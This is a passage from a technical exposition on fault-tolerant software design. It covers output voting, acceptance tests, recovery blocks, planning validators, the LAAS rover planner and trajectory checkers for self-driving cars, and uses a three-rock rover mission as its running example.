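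A small program called a *conformance wrapper* sits in front of each server and translates between the server's own handles and a shared set of identifiers. Suppose a client creates a file and one server returns the handle 7F3A while another returns 0092. Both wrappers replace the handle with the same identifier, say 4-1, and record which handle it stands for. When the client later requests 4-1, each wrapper looks up its own server's handle. Another function converts the data a server stores into a common *abstract state*, which leaves out details such as where files sit on the disk. The replicas can then compare their states even though their stored data look different, and a damaged replica can restore its files from the others.

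Translation could not handle the time at which a file last changed, because each server reads its own clock. One replica, the *primary*, therefore proposes a time that they all use. A faulty primary could send the same wrong time to every replica. If it kept repeating an old time, the replicas would still agree, but client programs would not detect that files had changed and would keep using outdated copies. To prevent this, each replica checks that the proposed time is close to its own clock and that the times keep increasing. The system needs this acceptance test because comparing replicas cannot detect an error in a value they all share.

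Rodrigues and colleagues also list what can make the method impractical. Engineers may not know exactly how a product behaves, or a wrapper may be unable to reach data that affect the results. If the products behave very differently, the wrappers become complicated and may introduce faults of their own. For the file server, the same wrapper works with different products because they all follow NFS. This saves work, but a mistake in that wrapper could affect every replica.

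A standard form would remove some differences between the rover's planners. In the LAAS experiments, one domain model gave positions as coordinates and the other as place names, so a wrapper could convert the coordinates to names. The plans ABC and BAC would still differ. Reducing each plan to the set of rocks it visits would make them match, but CBA would also match, because it visits the same rocks.

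A better standard form would record only whether A or C comes first. All three valid plans then become "A first", while CBA becomes "C first", so comparing the forms shows the difference. An engineer designing this form has to know that the order of A and C matters, but not which order is right. Anyone who knows that much can probably find out the rule and check each plan directly. The form doesn't help with the more likely mistake, in which nobody thought about the order.

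### Allowing a margin of difference

The A320's flight control computers tolerate small differences between their two lanes. One lane calculates commands for the control surfaces, such as the elevators on the tail, and the other monitors it. The computer disconnects itself only if their results differ by more than a threshold for a set time (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001, *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*).

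Suppose the lanes read the pilot's stick a hundredth of a second apart while the correct elevator angle is changing by 20 degrees a second. Their commands will differ by 0.2 degrees even though neither lane is faulty. A threshold of 0.1 degrees could therefore disconnect a healthy computer. Raising the threshold to 1 degree and requiring the difference to last a tenth of a second keeps the healthy computer connected, but the comparison will then miss a constant error of 0.8 degrees, or an error of 5 degrees that disappears after a twentieth of a second.

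The engineers must set the allowed difference wide enough to avoid needless disconnections but tight enough that the aircraft can withstand any undetected error. Briere and colleagues count the sources of harmless difference, including inaccurate sensors and computers that run slightly out of step. They then assess how the largest undetectable errors would affect the aircraft's handling and the loads on its structure. The monitoring lane also compares its calculated position for each control surface with the surface's actual position, which can reveal a fault in the machinery that moves the surface.

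This works because a small change in a command usually has a small effect on the aircraft, but this is not true of plans. One could measure the distance between two rover plans by counting the swaps of consecutive rocks needed to turn one into the other. ABC is one swap from both ACB and BAC, which are two swaps from each other.

| Swaps allowed | Pairs of different valid plans that match | Pairs of a valid and an invalid plan that match |
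|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| 1 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 9 |

With a tolerance of one swap, two valid plans still fail to match. The same tolerance matches ACB with CAB, even though CAB wrongly visits C before A. A tolerance wide enough to match every pair of valid plans misses most of the errors. Even in numerical tasks, versions can disagree near a threshold after their values are rounded.

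### Comparing what programs do

Two correct programs for sorting a list can have completely different code but return the same sorted list, so an engineer can detect that they agree by comparing their outputs rather than their code. The engineer can run many candidate programs on the same inputs, group those that always return the same outputs, and count the programs in each group as votes for the same answer, even if their code differs.

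Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, used this to detect errors in programs written by language models. They had a model write ten programs for each task and made about 1,000 test inputs by altering examples that came with the task. They then repeatedly chose an input and two of the programs at random and checked whether the outputs differed. The *incoherence*, *I*, is the probability that they do. The error, *E*, is the probability that a randomly chosen program returns a wrong output on a random input. If each input has one right output, then

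*I* ≤ 2*E*.

When two programs' outputs differ, at least one must be wrong. If each program has an error rate of *E*, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2*E*, so programs that disagree 20 percent of the time must each be wrong at least 10 percent of the time. This gives a minimum error rate even when nobody knows the right outputs.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 language models on two collections of short Python tasks. They counted an error on a task as detected if the programs for that task disagreed at least once.

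| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 426 | 164 |
| Tasks with errors that incoherence detected | 69% | 66% |
| Average error, all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Average error, tasks with no disagreement | 19% | 5% |

Measuring incoherence identified about two thirds of the tasks with errors. Complete agreement was weaker evidence, especially on MBPP, where programs that never disagreed were still wrong 19 percent of the time. Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous task descriptions, if the programs all implemented a different interpretation from the reference program.

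With OpenAI's GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs per task detected 40 percent of the tasks with errors. Ten programs detected 72 percent and fifty detected 81 percent, but the cost rose from about $9 for ten to $44 for fifty. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes the model's choices more varied, increased detection from 54 to 81 percent at almost no extra cost. This variety, which deterministic inference aims to remove, is useful because a model that wrote the same program every time would have an incoherence of zero, however bad the program was.

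No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically on every input, so the test has to rely on samples. If 299 independent random comparisons find no difference, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the incoherence is at most 1 percent. That may be too high for a critical system, since many of the missile programs failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. The estimate also depends on the test inputs resembling those the program will receive in use.

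Valentin and colleagues' claim that their method never produces false positives depends on their assumption that each task has one correct function. Suppose the task is to write a planner for the rover, and correct planners return ABC, ACB and BAC equally often. Two of them will disagree with probability 2/3. The formula would then give an error rate of at least 33 percent, although every planner is correct.

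Simulating the plans and comparing where the rover ends up would not help either, because ABC, BAC and CBA all end with the rover back at its base with three photographs. If the simulator included the rule about A and C, it could reject CBA without a second plan to compare.

Engineers could instead give the planners a problem that has only one right answer. Suppose that on a test mission the rover can photograph C only in the morning and A only in the afternoon. A sound planner should report that no valid plan exists, while a planner that lacks the rule will return one that visits C first. Two sound planners will give the same answer on every such mission if both can search thoroughly enough to establish that no plan exists. But engineers have to think of missions on which the missing rule matters, and if both planners lack it, both will wrongly report that the mission is possible.

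## Acceptance tests built from a separate specification

An acceptance test checks whether a single output *y* is in *V*(*x*), so the number of valid answers doesn't matter. But someone has to write a new test for each task. Avižienis considers this the most fundamental difference from voting, since a voter can apply the same general rule to the outputs of any set of programs.

### The recovery block

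The recovery block builds an acceptance test into a running program. Brian Randell described it in 1975, in a paper reprinted three years later (Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*). Randell wanted systems to recover from mistakes in their own design as well as from broken parts. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, explains the procedure in detail:

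1. The system records the program's current state.
2. It runs the first version.
3. It applies the acceptance test to the result. If the result passes, the program continues.
4. If the result fails, or the version crashes or runs out of time, the system restores the recorded state and runs the next version.
5. If no version passes, the whole block fails. The surrounding program may itself be part of a larger recovery block, which can then try an alternative of its own.

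Restoring the state prevents one version's mistakes from affecting the next. Suppose the first planner marks rock A as photographed and then produces a plan that fails the test. If the state weren't restored, the second planner would read the mark and leave A out. Because the system undoes everything the first planner did, it doesn't need to identify the error. Copying the whole memory each time would be slow, so the system saves a variable's old value only when a version is about to change it for the first time. The system cannot undo a drive, so it has to test the plan before the rover moves.

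The versions don't have to be equally good. In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, the program tries to add an item to a list, but the test requires only that the list be consistent afterwards. If the first two versions fail, a third leaves the list unchanged and warns that the item is lost, which is still acceptable to the surrounding program.

Melliar-Smith also suggests using an older release as the backup. An aircraft's first flight control program may be simple and very thoroughly checked, but airlines will later want changes that save fuel or smooth the ride. Engineers could run the improved program first and keep the original and its acceptance test in case the new one fails.

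### Full and partial tests

In another of Melliar-Smith's examples, a program sorts a list of numbers. The acceptance test checks that the result is in ascending order and that the numbers have the same sum as before. If the list is 3, 1, 2, the correct result 1, 2, 3 passes, but so does 2, 2, 2. To rule this out, the test would also have to check that the result contains exactly the original numbers.

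A *full* test checks every requirement and accepts exactly the outputs in *V*(*x*). A *partial* test checks only some of the requirements. If it checks those correctly, it accepts everything in *V*(*x*) along with some wrong outputs, so it can cause false acceptances but no false rejections. These are some partial tests for the rover:

| Kind of test | What it checks | A plan it would reject |
|---|---|---|
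| Range | Every place in the plan is on the map | One that visits a rock D that does not exist |
| Timing | The rover returns before dark | One that ends at midnight |
| Consistency | Each drive starts where the last one ended | One that drives from A to B and then from C to the base |
| Safety limit | The battery never falls below 20 percent | One with a long detour |

All four would accept CBA if the drive was short enough, because none of them checks the order of the rocks.

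Designers often choose partial tests to save computing time. Some had suggested that a test should take only a tenth as long as the calculation it checks. Melliar-Smith thought this optimistic and expected a thorough test to take about as long as the calculation. A test can take much longer if it has to examine data that the calculation never touched. A heap is a partly sorted structure that lets a program find its largest item quickly. Adding an item to a heap of a million, for example, takes about twenty steps, but checking the order of the whole heap takes about a million.

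A test that needs less computation can still be thorough if it checks that the program correctly changed the few items it should have changed and nothing else. If the heap was in order before and each operation passes such a test, the heap will stay in order.

False rejections are easier to discover than false acceptances. The system can log every rejected result, and engineers who examine the log will find any that were correct, but the log won't include wrong results that passed.

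### A plan validator for the rover

A *plan validator* is a program that checks whether a plan is valid by simulating it. To the validator, the plan BAC is a list of seven actions: three drives to rocks, three photographs and a drive back to the base. The whole validator fits in eleven lines:

```
 1  position = base, photos = none
 2  for each action in the plan:
 3      if the action is "drive from p to q":
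 4          reject unless position = p and the map has a route from p to q
 5          position = q
 6      else if the action is "photograph r":
 7          reject unless position = r
 8          reject if r = C and photos does not include A
 9          add r to photos
10      else reject
11  accept if photos includes A, B and C and position = base, else reject
```

Line 1 sets the starting state. Lines 4 and 7 check the *preconditions* of each action, which are the conditions that must hold before the rover can carry it out. Lines 5 and 9 update the state with the action's *effects*. Line 8 is the rule about A and C, and line 11 checks the goals. For the plan BAC, the simulation runs as follows:

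| Action | What the validator checks | Position afterwards | Photos afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from base to B | Rover is at the base, route exists | B | none |
| Photograph B | Rover is at B | B | B |
| Drive from B to A | Rover is at B, route exists | A | B |
| Photograph A | Rover is at A | A | A, B |
| Drive from A to C | Rover is at A, route exists | C | A, B |
| Photograph C | Rover is at C, photos include A | C | A, B, C |
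| Drive from C to base | Rover is at C, route exists | base | A, B, C |

The validator accepts the plan, and it also accepts ABC and ACB. It rejects CBA at the second action, because the rover would photograph C when it had no photograph of A.

The validator checks a plan by simulating it, so it doesn't need a list of valid plans. With twelve rocks and the same rule, half of the 479,001,600 possible orders are valid. A planner may have to search many of them to find a good one, but the validator only has to simulate the plan's 25 actions.

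### Validators for planning languages

The rover's validator has the mission's rules written into its code. A general validator reads the rules from a file, so it can check plans for any task. Researchers usually write these files in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Each file gives the preconditions and effects of each kind of action, along with the starting state and the goals.

Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, a validator of this kind. The organisers of an international planning competition used it to check several thousand plans. VAL can also suggest how to repair a plan that fails.

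VAL has to check some conditions throughout an action as well as at its start. Suppose a battery's charge above its safe minimum, *t* hours into a three-hour drive, is

*t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1.

The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, so both ends look safe. But after one hour it is −1, which means the charge has fallen below the minimum. A validator must therefore check whether the expression reaches zero at any time during the drive.

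A validator can also contain faults. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL sometimes treated different facts as the same. If an action required a relation P to hold between objects OA and OB, VAL would accept it when P held between O and AOB instead, since both pairs of names spell OAOB when joined. They used this fault to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also rejected some valid plans containing an action without preconditions. Neither problem had shown up on the competition tasks.

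Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore wrote a validator and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They wrote a mathematical definition of a valid plan, then proved that the validator accepts a plan exactly when the plan meets this definition and the problem is well formed. The definition is easier for people to check than the corresponding part of VAL because it takes 50 lines instead of 224. The validator ran about as fast as VAL on most of the competition tasks. The proof does not cover the part of the program that reads the input files, so a fault there could still cause a wrong result.

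*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended this work to plans whose actions take time and may overlap. In its example, passengers use two elevators, and a door must stay open while someone is entering. If a passenger enters from minute 2 to minute 3, the validator must reject a plan that shuts the door at minute 2.5. Abdulaziz and Koller point out that a validator makes a plan more trustworthy mainly because it should be simpler than the planner and easier to inspect. Complicated timing rules weaken this advantage.

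### Why the rules must come from elsewhere

Even a validator that has been proven correct can only apply the rules in its file. If that file is the planner's own domain model and lacks the rule about A and C, the validator has no line 8 and accepts CBA. It can still detect when a faulty search engine breaks the model's rules, but it needs a separate specification to detect the missing rule.

NASA engineers faced this problem with the Remote Agent, a set of programs that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft during an experiment in 1999. Its planner made random choices as it searched, so it could return different plans for the same goals. No one would check a plan before the spacecraft carried it out, so the engineers had to test the planner thoroughly on the ground. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe needing a specification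 to test the plans against. They considered using the planner's domain model but saw "little point in validating the model against itself".

They used two kinds of check. The first tested whether plans obeyed the domain model. Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, describe a program that loaded each plan into a database and translated the model's more than 200 constraints into database queries. One constraint said that whenever the spacecraft's engine was idle, a period of thrust had to follow immediately. In logical form, this is

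for every idle period *x*, there is a thrust period *y* that starts exactly when *x* ends.

If the engine is idle until 2:00 and the next thrust starts at 2:05, the query reports the idle period as a violation. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes.

A plan with no idle periods also satisfies this constraint, but only because there is nothing to check. The program reported such cases separately so that testers would not mistake them for evidence that the planner handled idle periods correctly.

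The second kind of check used requirements written separately from the domain model, so an error in the model could not automatically carry over into them. Smith and colleagues wrote the small set of requirements in formal logic and asked spacecraft experts, who didn't need to understand the planner's language, to review English translations. Another program then checked each plan against the logical versions.

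Some of the separate checks caught mistakes in translating rules into constraints. The planner's language was so limited that engineers sometimes had to split one simple rule into several constraints. Feather and Smith describe how the testers used a less restrictive database language to write the original rule as a single query. If the engineers had split the rule incorrectly, a plan could satisfy all the constraints and still fail the query.

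The testers also had to find faults in the checking program. When it reported many violations, it was usually because its author had misunderstood the planner's language. To look for false acceptances, the author put errors into good plans and checked whether the program found them.

One round of testing covered 289 cases and took about six weeks of work. Over the whole project, the team recorded 51 bugs that affected whether plans were correct and 33 that stopped the planner from finding a plan in time. The planner then worked without fault during the experiment in space. Smith and colleagues still had no objective measure of its reliability, and they warned that their requirements might be incomplete or the English translations wrong.

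A separate specification cannot include a requirement that nobody knew about. Melliar-Smith notes that testing, mathematical proof and recovery blocks all depend on a correct specification of the system. Using all three would not reveal a mistake in that specification.

### Error rates with two versions

Suppose a recovery block has two versions, each right 95 percent of the time. Its acceptance test rejects 2 percent of correct outputs and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones. Assume for now that all these errors are independent.

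Out of 10,000 tasks, the first version is right on 9,500, and the test accepts 9,310 of these correct outputs and 50 of the 500 wrong ones. The second version runs on the remaining 640 tasks, where the test accepts about 596 correct outputs and about 3 wrong ones. On the other 41 or so, the test rejects both versions' outputs and the system reports a failure.

The system therefore delivers a correct answer 99.06 percent of the time, delivers a wrong one 0.53 percent of the time, and signals failure the remaining 0.41 percent. A single version without a test would be wrong 5 percent of the time.

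In general, let *c* be the probability that a version is right, *b* the test's false rejection rate and *a* its false acceptance rate. The test rejects an output with probability

*r* = *cb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*),

which is 0.064 here. With two versions,

P(correct) = *c*(1 − *b*)(1 + *r*)

P(wrong) = (1 − *c*)*a*(1 + *r*)

P(failure) = *r*².

The number of valid answers does not appear in these formulas. When the test rejects an output, there is a 70 percent chance that the output is wrong. By contrast, when two rover planners with the same error rate return different plans, there is a 13.9 percent chance that at least one plan is wrong.

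Adding a third version raises the share of correct answers to 99.44 percent, but the share of wrong answers stays at 0.53 percent. An extra version helps only when the test has rejected the earlier outputs, so it cannot correct a wrong answer that the test has accepted. To deliver fewer wrong answers, engineers have to improve the versions or the test. Halving the test's false acceptance rate to 5 percent would reduce the share of wrong answers to 0.27 percent.

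Melliar-Smith reached a similar conclusion about nested recovery blocks. Adding versions beyond the second makes little difference, but the false acceptance rate, *a*, is very important. If a block contains *M* smaller blocks, its test reduces errors from one level to the next only when *aM* is less than 1. A false acceptance rate of 10 percent therefore limits a block to nine smaller ones.

Errors are rarely independent. According to Powell and colleagues, recovery blocks fail mainly because of related faults, either in several versions or in a version and the acceptance test. These two cases have very different results. Suppose each version is wrong on 5 percent of tasks, as in the earlier calculation, but both give the same wrong answer on 1 percent. Because those outputs are identical, the test either accepts both or rejects both.

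| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Failure signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 99.06% | 0.53% | 0.41% |
| The versions share some errors | 98.41% | 0.51% | 1.08% |
| The test always accepts those shared errors | 98.41% | 1.41% | 0.18% |

If the versions make the same errors but the test does not share them, the test still catches most of them, and the system signals more failures without delivering more wrong answers. Output comparison would accept all of these errors. If the test always accepts them too, the proportion of wrong answers nearly triples. The test would accept them if it took its rules from a domain model that both planners used.

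Melliar-Smith doubted that recovery blocks alone could make flight control programs reliable enough, because an acceptance test is likely to resemble the checks engineers run before use and miss the same faults. Those checks are so thorough that the few remaining faults are mostly ones they cannot detect.

### Combining tests with votes

Engineers have combined acceptance tests with voting in two ways. A *consensus recovery block* votes first and uses the test only if the vote is inconclusive. *Acceptance voting* tests every output, then votes on those that pass.

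Vouk and McAllister describe acceptance voting as a remedy for tasks with few possible outputs. If three versions answer a yes-or-no question, at least two must agree, so a consensus recovery block, which tests outputs only when no two agree, never uses its test. Acceptance voting tests each output before the vote, which can remove some of the wrong answers.

The order also matters for the rover, even though its task has several valid answers. Suppose three planners return plans, the vote requires a majority of the plans in it, and the test knows the rule about A and C:

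| Plans | Consensus recovery block | Acceptance voting |
|---|---|---|
| ABC, ACB, BAC | No majority, so the test checks ABC and accepts it | All three pass, but there is no majority |
| ABC, CBA, CBA | CBA wins the vote and is never tested | Only ABC passes, so it wins |

The consensus recovery block handles disagreement between correct planners well, but it sends the rover to C first when two planners make the same mistake. Acceptance voting avoids this, but it delivers no plan when all three plans are valid and different. A plurality vote that breaks ties at random fixes that problem, because any plan it picks will be valid.

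In experiments with their twenty programs, Vouk and McAllister found that the consensus recovery block was usually the most reliable method, while acceptance voting was generally less reliable than the others. These results may not apply to tasks like the rover's, because the programs calculated numbers that had one right value and the acceptance test was another of the twenty programs. A test like that would reject most valid plans, because it would accept only plans that matched its own.

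When very many answers are valid and a real acceptance test is available, adding a vote can increase the number of wrong answers delivered. Suppose correct outputs never match, and two of three versions return the same wrong answer on 1 percent of tasks. A consensus recovery block delivers all of these wrong answers, because only wrong outputs can win its vote. In acceptance voting, a test with a false acceptance rate of 10 percent accepts the shared wrong answer on 0.1 percent of tasks, where it outvotes the one correct output two to one. An ordinary recovery block with the same test and no vote delivers the shared wrong answer on only about 0.07 percent of tasks if it runs the versions in random order, because the correct one comes first a third of the time.

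## Checking a plan before and during its execution

A plan validator checks a plan before the rover moves, but a valid plan can still fail if a boulder blocks the route from A to B or the camera jams. The planner may also search for so long that there is no plan to validate. The LAAS group's fault-tolerant planner therefore runs checks both before the robot moves and during the mission. Lussier, Gallien and colleagues presented this planner in 2007, and Powell and colleagues later described it in their history of the field.

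### Four ways to detect a planning error

The design has four detectors:

- A *watchdog timer* starts when the system asks for a plan and raises an alarm if none arrives within a set time.
- A *plan analyser* is an acceptance test, such as a plan validator, that checks the finished plan before the robot carries it out.
- A *plan failure detector* reports any action that fails while the robot is carrying out the plan.
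- An *on-line goal checker* keeps track of which goals the robot has actually reached.

On the rover's mission, they would detect different problems at different times:

| Problem | Detector that reports it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The planner searches endlessly | Watchdog timer | Before the rover moves |
| The plan visits C before A | Plan analyser, if its rules include the order | Before the rover moves |
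| A boulder blocks the route to B | Plan failure detector | During the drive |
| The plan leaves out B | Plan analyser, or otherwise the goal checker | Before the rover moves, or after the plan ends |

The order CBA is the hardest of these to catch. Without a plan analyser, the planner produces CBA on time, every drive and photograph succeeds, and the rover returns with all three photographs. The other three detectors report nothing unless someone has written the order of A and C into the goals.

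The watchdog and the plan failure detector can also raise alarms about good plans. If the time limit is ten minutes, the watchdog stops a planner that would have returned a good plan after eleven. The plan failure detector reports the boulder whether the planner made a mistake or the boulder was missing from every map.

### Switching between two planners

The LAAS design keeps its second planner only for recovery. A small program called FTplan switches planners when a detector raises an alarm. FTplan has no backup, so it must be simple enough for engineers to show, or at least reasonably assume, that it contains no faults.

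The planners can run at the same time or one after the other. Powell and colleagues give the algorithm for running them in sequence:

1. FTplan checks which goals the robot can still reach. If there are none left, the mission ends.
2. It chooses a planner, starts the watchdog and asks for a plan. If the last plan failed during execution, it tries a different planner first.
3. If the time runs out or the plan analyser rejects the plan, FTplan marks that planner as failed and tries the other one. If both fail in a row from the same situation, it reports that the mission has failed, so that the operator can put the robot into a safe state.
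4. If the plan passes, FTplan clears the marks and the robot carries out the plan.
5. When the plan ends or fails, FTplan updates the goals and starts again from step 1.

Suppose planner 1 runs out of time and planner 2 returns ABC. The rover photographs A, but a boulder stops it on the way to B. FTplan removes A from the list and calls planner 1 for a plan to photograph B and C and return to base.

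Planner 1 runs again even though it has already failed once. Powell and colleagues use this rule because a correct plan can fail through bad luck, and a faulty planner may still work well in situations that don't activate the fault. Planner 1 now has a smaller problem to solve from a different starting point, so it may succeed this time.

An ordinary recovery block restores the saved state before trying the second version. FTplan can't put the rover back at its base with a full battery, so the next planner has to start from wherever the rover has stopped. Some goals may be out of reach by then. The mission can therefore end at step 1 without an alarm even though the rover has missed a goal.

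### Two simulated rovers and 28 faults

Powell and colleagues built a prototype with three of the four detectors, leaving out the plan analyser, whose design they considered a research topic in its own right. They then compared two simulated rovers, one with a single planner and the other with the same planner plus a second one under FTplan's control. The first planner's domain model was mature and had already guided a real robot several times, while the second planner's model was new.

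A mutation tool, which deliberately changes a program or model, put 28 different faults into the first model on both rovers. For each fault, the rovers attempted each of four missions in each of four worlds with increasingly difficult obstacles. Small timing differences between the robot's programs could change the result even without a fault, so the researchers ran each of the 16 combinations three times. Each rover therefore completed 1,344 runs of about 20 minutes each.

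A mission counted as failed if the rover missed even one goal. With the second planner, failed missions fell by 41 percent in the three simpler worlds and by 29 percent over all four. The hardest world had long, thin obstacles, and even a planner without faults often found no plan there. Unavoidable failures like these lower the overall percentage reduction. For example, if the second planner prevents 41 of every 100 failures in the simpler worlds and the hardest world adds 41 unavoidable ones, the overall reduction is 41 in 141, or 29 percent.

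The second planner cost little. *Fault tolerant planning*, a longer article on the same design, reports no significant effect on performance.

These figures come from a favourable case, because the researchers put faults only into the first model. The second planner could have faults of its own, but never the one under test. If both models had lacked the same rule, switching planners would not have helped.

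The rover with two planners and an injected fault still did worse than the rover with one planner and no fault. The prototype detected a wrong plan only after it had failed during execution, which was sometimes too late. Suppose the orbiter passes overhead from minute 5 to minute 6, and a faulty plan has the rover still driving at that time. The goal checker can report at minute 6 that the rover has sent no data, but by then the pass is over and no new plan can use it. A plan analyser could have rejected the plan at minute 0, when the second planner still had time to produce a better one. Powell and colleagues expected an analyser to improve the results, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. That would depend on how many of the 28 faults led to plans that broke the analyser's rules.

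### Blocking dangerous commands

Engineers can also check each command just before the robot carries it out. In the LAAS robots, a program breaks each planned action into simpler requests to the wheels, camera and other parts. A *safety bag* intercepts these requests and rejects any that would break a fixed safety rule. In *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues describe the safety bag in the LAAS architecture, which the group used on a robot guide at a space museum in Toulouse. They trace the idea to Elektra, an Austrian railway signalling system. Elektra also used redundancy, with two channels of deliberately different design (Kantz and Koza, 1995, *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*).

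A safety bag checks each request using only the robot's current state and the rules, so it works the same way however many plans are valid. The rules might forbid a satellite from firing its thrusters while its camera lens is exposed, or a robot from driving fast with its arm extended.

Some rules require one activity to succeed before another starts. If *x* is a request to photograph C and *q* is a request to photograph A, the safety bag accepts *x* at time *t* only if

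some request *q* ended successfully at a time before *t*.

This rule would stop the plan CBA, but only after the rover had driven to C. The safety bag would reject the request for the photograph, the plan failure detector would report the rejection, and FTplan would request a plan starting at C from the other planner. The rover would lose time and battery charge. A plan analyser with the same rule would have rejected CBA before the rover left the base.

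Other rules forbid two activities from happening at the same time. When the second request arrives, the safety bag can either reject it or interrupt the first activity. If the satellite is taking a photograph when it receives a request to fire its thrusters, rejecting the request saves the photograph. Interrupting the photograph is better if the thrusters are needed to avoid a collision. The engineers have to choose in advance what the safety bag will do for each rule.

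### How reliably a rover enforced its rules

In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues measured how well a simulated rover's control software enforced 21 such rules. They randomly deleted, added or reordered requests in the script of a normal mission, which gave them 293 usable scripts with requests at the wrong moment. They ran these scripts on an established version of the software, called GenoM, and on an early and a later version built with BIP, a framework for generating software from formal models.

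The table shows how often each version reacted correctly when it needed to enforce a rule.

| Kind of rule | GenoM | Early BIP | Later BIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialise a module before using it | 100% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| Stop an activity when an overriding request arrives | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Complete the required activities first | 0% | 0% | 99.4% |
| Never run two conflicting activities together | 0% | 100% | 100% |
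| All rules | 93.1% | 96.3% | 99.7% |

GenoM had no protection for the third and fourth kinds of rule. The early BIP version was supposed to enforce the third kind, which includes rules like the one about A and C, but its developers had accidentally left out the necessary component. An engineer can't tell this from the overall score of 96.3 percent, because most of the dangerous requests involved other rules. Engineers therefore have to test a safety bag on each rule separately.

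The extra protection in the early BIP version also had a drawback, as the software froze in 42 of the 293 runs. This version completed 72.7 percent of its runs without problems, slightly fewer than GenoM's 74.1 percent, even though BIP enforced more rules. The later BIP version completed 95.9 percent without problems.

GenoM enforced a rule unnecessarily 0.1 percent of the time, and the BIP versions never did. These false alarms came from a GenoM feature that its documentation didn't mention, so the mistake was in the test's rules.

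Some of the later version's apparent failures were also errors in the test. It recorded requests and replies from outside the software, so it could record two nearly simultaneous events in the wrong order. Powell and colleagues concluded that this explained every apparent failure to enforce a rule in the later version. They warned that the same effect could make a real failure look like correct behaviour, which nobody would have a reason to investigate.

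### A vote for tasks with many answers

Designers of self-driving cars face the same problem as the LAAS group, because there are usually many safe ways to drive down a road. Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems, explained in a summary of its 2024 Driving AI event that a majority vote among three systems is well defined only for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to brake.

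Mobileye's alternative has three parts. The *Primary* proposes a trajectory, the path the car is to follow. The *Guardian* checks that trajectory without producing one of its own. If the Guardian rejects it, the car follows a trajectory from the *Fallback*. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a design by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz that has the same three roles and a separate subsystem that decides which output to use.

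Slides from Mobileye state a theorem about this arrangement. If each part fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the whole system's error is of the order of ε². A short calculation shows why. Suppose each part is wrong with probability exactly ε. The car then follows a wrong trajectory in three cases:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts its trajectory, with probability ε².
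- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its trajectory and the Fallback is wrong too, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The Primary is right, but the Guardian rejects its trajectory and the Fallback is wrong, also with probability ε²(1 − ε).

The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as the error rate of a majority vote among three systems on a yes-or-no question. If each part is wrong 1 percent of the time, the car follows a wrong trajectory about 0.03 percent of the time, no matter how many safe trajectories there are.

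As with voting, this result depends on the Primary and the Guardian failing independently. If the Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts the error in 0.1 percent of all cases, instead of 0.01 percent, the car follows a wrong trajectory in about 0.12 percent of cases, four times as often. This could happen if both failed to recognise the same pedestrian.

### Checking what the car perceives

A trajectory checker needs a *world model*, which is the car's computed picture of the road, the objects around it and how they are likely to move. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) surveys designs that check trajectories and finds that the simplest ones take their world model from the system they are checking. If that model is missing a pedestrian, a trajectory straight through the pedestrian passes the check. A plan validator that takes its rules from the planner's domain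 model likewise misses errors in that model.

Such mistakes are common. In a study of supervised test drives cited by Hanselaar and colleagues, faults accounted for only 14 percent of the occasions when automated driving ended early, while *functional insufficiencies* accounted for 69 percent. These are limits of the design that become dangerous in particular circumstances, such as an object detector's inability to spot a partly hidden pedestrian.

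A checker with its own world model can catch the missing pedestrian, but that model may also contain a "ghost", an object that isn't there. The checker then rejects a safe trajectory, and in many designs the car brakes hard. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example in the fast lane or on a railway crossing. Adding checkers causes more of these unnecessary stops if any one checker can stop the car. For example, three checkers that each wrongly reject 1 percent of safe trajectories, independently, will together stop the car on about 3 percent of them.

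Some designs go further and compare the world models directly. Two sound perception systems differ in many ways that don't matter, so this comparison stops the car too often, just as an exact comparison of two sound planners would reject too many plans. Another design lets the planner use only the space that both world models show as free. The car then treats a falsely detected obstacle as real and plans around it, which prevents many sudden stops but makes the driving more cautious.

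### Testing every trajectory against every world model

Hanselaar and colleagues' Safety Shell uses several complete driving systems, called channels. Each has its own world model and plans its own trajectory. The system tests every trajectory against every world model, so three channels require nine tests. Each test estimates the risk at each moment of the next few seconds. To do this, it multiplies the probability of each possible accident by its severity and adds the results.

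In one test scenario, there is a pedestrian ahead and another car in the next lane. Channel 1 misses the pedestrian, so it might plan to drive straight on. Channel 2 misses the car, so it might plan to swerve into the next lane. Comparing the two trajectories would show only that they differ. Checking each trajectory against the other channel's world model can show that both are dangerous.

The Safety Shell can wait before acting on a danger. For each trajectory, it calculates the *last safe intervention time*, which is how long the car can follow that trajectory before it must brake as hard as possible to avoid unreasonable risk. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards an obstacle 59 metres away and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so it can drive another 34 metres, or 1.7 seconds, before braking.

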